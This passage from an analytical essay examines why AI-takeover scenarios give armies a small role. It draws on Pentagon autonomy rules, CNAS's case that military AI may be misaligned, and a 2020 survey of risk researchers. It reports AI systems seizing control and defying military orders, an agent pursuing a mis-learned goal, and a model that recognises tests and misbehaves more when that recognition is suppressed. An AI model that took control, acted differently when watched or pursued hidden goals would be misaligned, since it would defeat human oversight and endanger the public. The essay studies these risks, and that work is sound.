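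If the damage to infrastructure was bad enough, a failure might be irrecoverable even if AI didn't control the military. In a milder failure, an army run by people could help society recover. Armies are unusually well prepared for this, because they keep their own lorries, fuel, radios and field hospitals, and practise working without civilian services. An army that used the same software as the freight companies would lose this advantage, because both might stop working at the same time.

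### The image of the killer robot

Christiano is the only writer who states a reason for giving defence a small role. He wants to correct the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe. The other plausible explanations are inferences from the stories and from how armed forces work.

His explanation fits the 2019 post well, but not his story of April 2021, in which defence contractors use AI from the start. It also does little to explain the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, which discusses soldiers and police at some length. If officials automate an army over 20 years, one contract at a time, the process looks nothing like a surprise attack by one machine, so Christiano could have included it without returning to the killer-robot story.

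Some readers thought Christiano's account still contained the older story. When one commenter contrasted it with earlier accounts of hyper-rational machines, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that Part II fairly closely matches Nick Bostrom's best-known story, in which an AI prepares in secret, turns on its makers and takes over. He quoted the passage about the ignored military order as the counterpart to the takeover. Another commenter, Zack Davis, described Part II as the same betrayal happening piecemeal, in many systems across society instead of one. On this reading, Christiano removed the surprise attack but kept the loss of the armed forces, and explained less about how it happened.

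### Daily sales and rare wars

If organisations delegate to AI when they can see that it works, we would expect armies to delegate late, because an army may wait decades to learn whether its software can win a war. A shop, by contrast, learns every day whether its software sets good prices. This would explain why writers who focus on competition and quick feedback write more about companies than about armies.

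However, states also compete when they aren't fighting. They watch one another's budgets, purchases and exercises, and fear of falling behind can lead a government to act even if it hasn't lost a battle. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of Defense accepted, as CNAS notes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The frightened officials in Christiano's 2021 story reason in a similar way, though the real department is still far less automated than theirs.

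On 30 September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the American armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The last new command was Space Command, in 2019. The Autonomous Warfare Command is still only a proposal. Officials have until October 2027 to establish a path to it, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the project's leaders had set earlier deadlines two months after the announcement.

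Without waiting for the new command, the army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 financial year. These purchasing plans don't show how much the equipment will decide on its own, but they do show that military competition can push governments to budget for automation without first suffering a defeat.

Wars have also been more common than this explanation assumes. The Korea Times cites an estimate that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. People still fly many of those drones, so the figure reflects a change in weapons more than delegation to AI. Even so, armies around the world have had several years of evidence about what cheap unmanned weapons can do.

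Rare wars could even make armies delegate sooner, because a system that seldom faces real conditions has few chances to fail. Suppose a program makes a serious mistake on one in 200 days of real use. A retailer that uses it every day has an 84 per cent chance of seeing a mistake within a year, while an army that uses it in combat on five days a year has a chance of about 2.5 per cent. The army may therefore trust the same program more than the retailer does.

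### Faults that exercises can miss

Armies hold exercises to make up for the lack of wars. CNAS gives several reasons to think that exercises will work less well for AI than for older weapons.

The older weapons sometimes failed. In 1991, a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three people. Failures like these led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace its rules step by step. They can't do this with a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers learned in training.

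A misaligned system can also pass a test because its wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. CNAS suggests that a military system could similarly learn to win battles without learning to avoid escalation. Testers could not see the difference in an exercise that ends when the battle does. A more capable version might make things worse, since it would be better at pursuing the wrong goal.

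Some AI models also seem to recognise tests. In certain evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this suspicion. A military exercise is also a test, so a model's good behaviour in one might be weak evidence of how it would behave in a war.

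CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use than elsewhere. War creates situations that models weren't trained for, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need systems that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and use force when authorized. Training a model to deceive only enemies is harder than training it not to deceive at all.

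Much of the evidence for this comes from contrived experiments, and CNAS acknowledges that misbehaviour in real use had so far been less severe. Little research has examined whether military settings make models behave worse. But the paper makes a good case that alignment matters for militaries as well as companies, and that it matters before robots control the battlefield. Its examples include systems that analyse intelligence and plan operations, which can mislead a commander even if they control no weapons.

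### Rules about weapons

Armed forces may delegate slowly because a particular person has to answer for each use of force. An officer who expects blame for a machine's mistake has a strong reason not to let the machine decide. The laws of war and the rules on new weapons add to this caution, while few companies have to check their scheduling software against such rules.

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

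According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, until early September, and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

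An update wouldn't necessarily loosen the rules. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, and that the new directive is supposed to keep autonomous weapons within the chain of command. But the memorandum requires officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. A supplier that wanted stricter limits than the government's could lose its contract, which would remove a restraint a little like the soldier's ability to refuse an order.

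The strongest evidence against this explanation is that military planners already expect people to have a smaller role. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new guidance on choosing targets, which describes a move from AI that advises and carries out orders to AI that decides. Bloomberg News later obtained the guidance. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates each action, with future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of war and their adversaries' progress. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the official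 was describing the present.

Rules also slow delegation only if people follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The GAO surveyed one official from each project about six principles for responsible AI that the department had set out in 2021. Six officials had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts. The sample is small, and the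 principles are advice rather than law, so the survey doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09.

The Pentagon has also begun to treat delay as a danger. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that defend against drones, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Lawyers should finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, and a request that goes unanswered for 30 days goes to the secretary's front office. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use these weapons, and hurrying makes sense when drones are attacking a base. But officials will probably reject fewer requests now that they have to explain each rejection.

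A more basic problem with this explanation is that Directive 3000.09 covers weapons. In the earlier example, the general whose lorries never leave for the port loses control to a logistics system, and the directive has no special rules for assigning lorries. CSIS argues that even the software linking sensors, planners and weapons in a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right, but that would require a new definition. Until there is one, the rules are strictest about the strike itself and may do little about how commanders come to depend on AI for the earlier steps.

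CNAS expects pressure to grow at those earlier steps. Agencies now limit what AI systems can see and do, but an intelligence system is more useful with access to more secrets, and a planning system is more useful when connected to the systems that issue commands. As the technology improves, agencies give up more by keeping the limits. No customer is involved, but this is the same pressure that leads companies to give their purchasing software a budget.

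### War as a separate scenario

Defence might play a small part in these stories because researchers discuss it elsewhere. Critch tells the flash war as a separate story, and Kulveit and colleagues treat the army as one part of the state. Neither gives this as the reason armies appear so little in the rest of the text, but a survey from the same period suggests that people who worked on AI risk did take war seriously.

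In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and divided 100 per cent of probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". The five were a takeover by a single superintelligent system, the two scenarios in Parts I and II of *What failure looks like*, a human war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse of AI.

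The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. Respondents therefore thought war about as probable as either half of Christiano's post. The median respondent gave a total of 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control (the single superintelligence and the two halves of the post).

Respondents disagreed a lot around these medians. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also reports that, for each scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70 per cent or more, while 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. Their confidence was also low, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

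The scenarios also overlap. Christiano names war as a possible trigger for the failures in Part II, so a respondent who expected war to trigger them could have chosen either Part II or war. One reader pointed out that the survey's definition would technically include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI could have prevented if anyone had built one. Clarke and his co-authors agreed that it was unclear whether respondents had read the definition that way, and advised treating the results cautiously.

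The survey is best read as a record of what these researchers thought in 2020, before Critch and Christiano published their 2021 stories, before drones became so important in Ukraine, and more than four years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their answers do support the idea that people put war in a category of its own. If they had thought war unimportant, they would presumably have given it less probability than the gradual scenarios.

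But giving war its own category leaves out what defence ministries hand to AI in peacetime. The survey's question was about a war between humans, which doesn't cover a ministry that lets AI plan its purchases, move its fuel and assess its enemies for 20 years without fighting anyone. The gradual stories mostly describe companies and civilian offices. This kind of delegation therefore gets little attention in either group of stories, even though it is just as gradual as delegation in a factory.

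### If armies went early

In Christiano's 2019 account, handing defence to AI early would not change the causes of losing control. Institutions would still pursue bad proxies, and training would still produce some influence-seeking systems. It probably wouldn't speed up the loss of control much either, since most of society's dependence on AI comes from civilian work. It would mainly make recovery less likely, because people would lose an organisation that could deliver food without the usual software, or guard a data centre while engineers shut it down. An aligned automated army could still do both, as Japan's might in Shulman's patchwork, but people would have to know it was aligned before relying on it.

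Critch's production web would also have the same cause whatever the army did, because companies automate to keep up with other companies. Automating the army could make the web easier or harder to reverse. In version 1c, governments could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war. A government with a large automated army might win that war quickly, or get its way by threatening it. But the army would need parts, fuel and software updates, and if it bought them from companies in the web, it couldn't fight those companies for long. In the flash war, by contrast, the handover of defence is the cause, so an earlier handover would make the danger arrive sooner.

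If defence were handed to AI first, the 2025 account by Kulveit and colleagues would change the most. They argue that states respond to their citizens partly because they need them as soldiers. If machines replaced soldiers while most people still had jobs, governments would lose one reason to listen but would still depend on workers for taxes. Strikes would still do damage, but the government would have automated police and troops that never refuse an order to break them up. Companies might also replace their workers sooner if they expected the government to contain the protests. The state would then start to become less responsive to its citizens before wages had fallen, and this would help cause the economic changes that the paper describes first.
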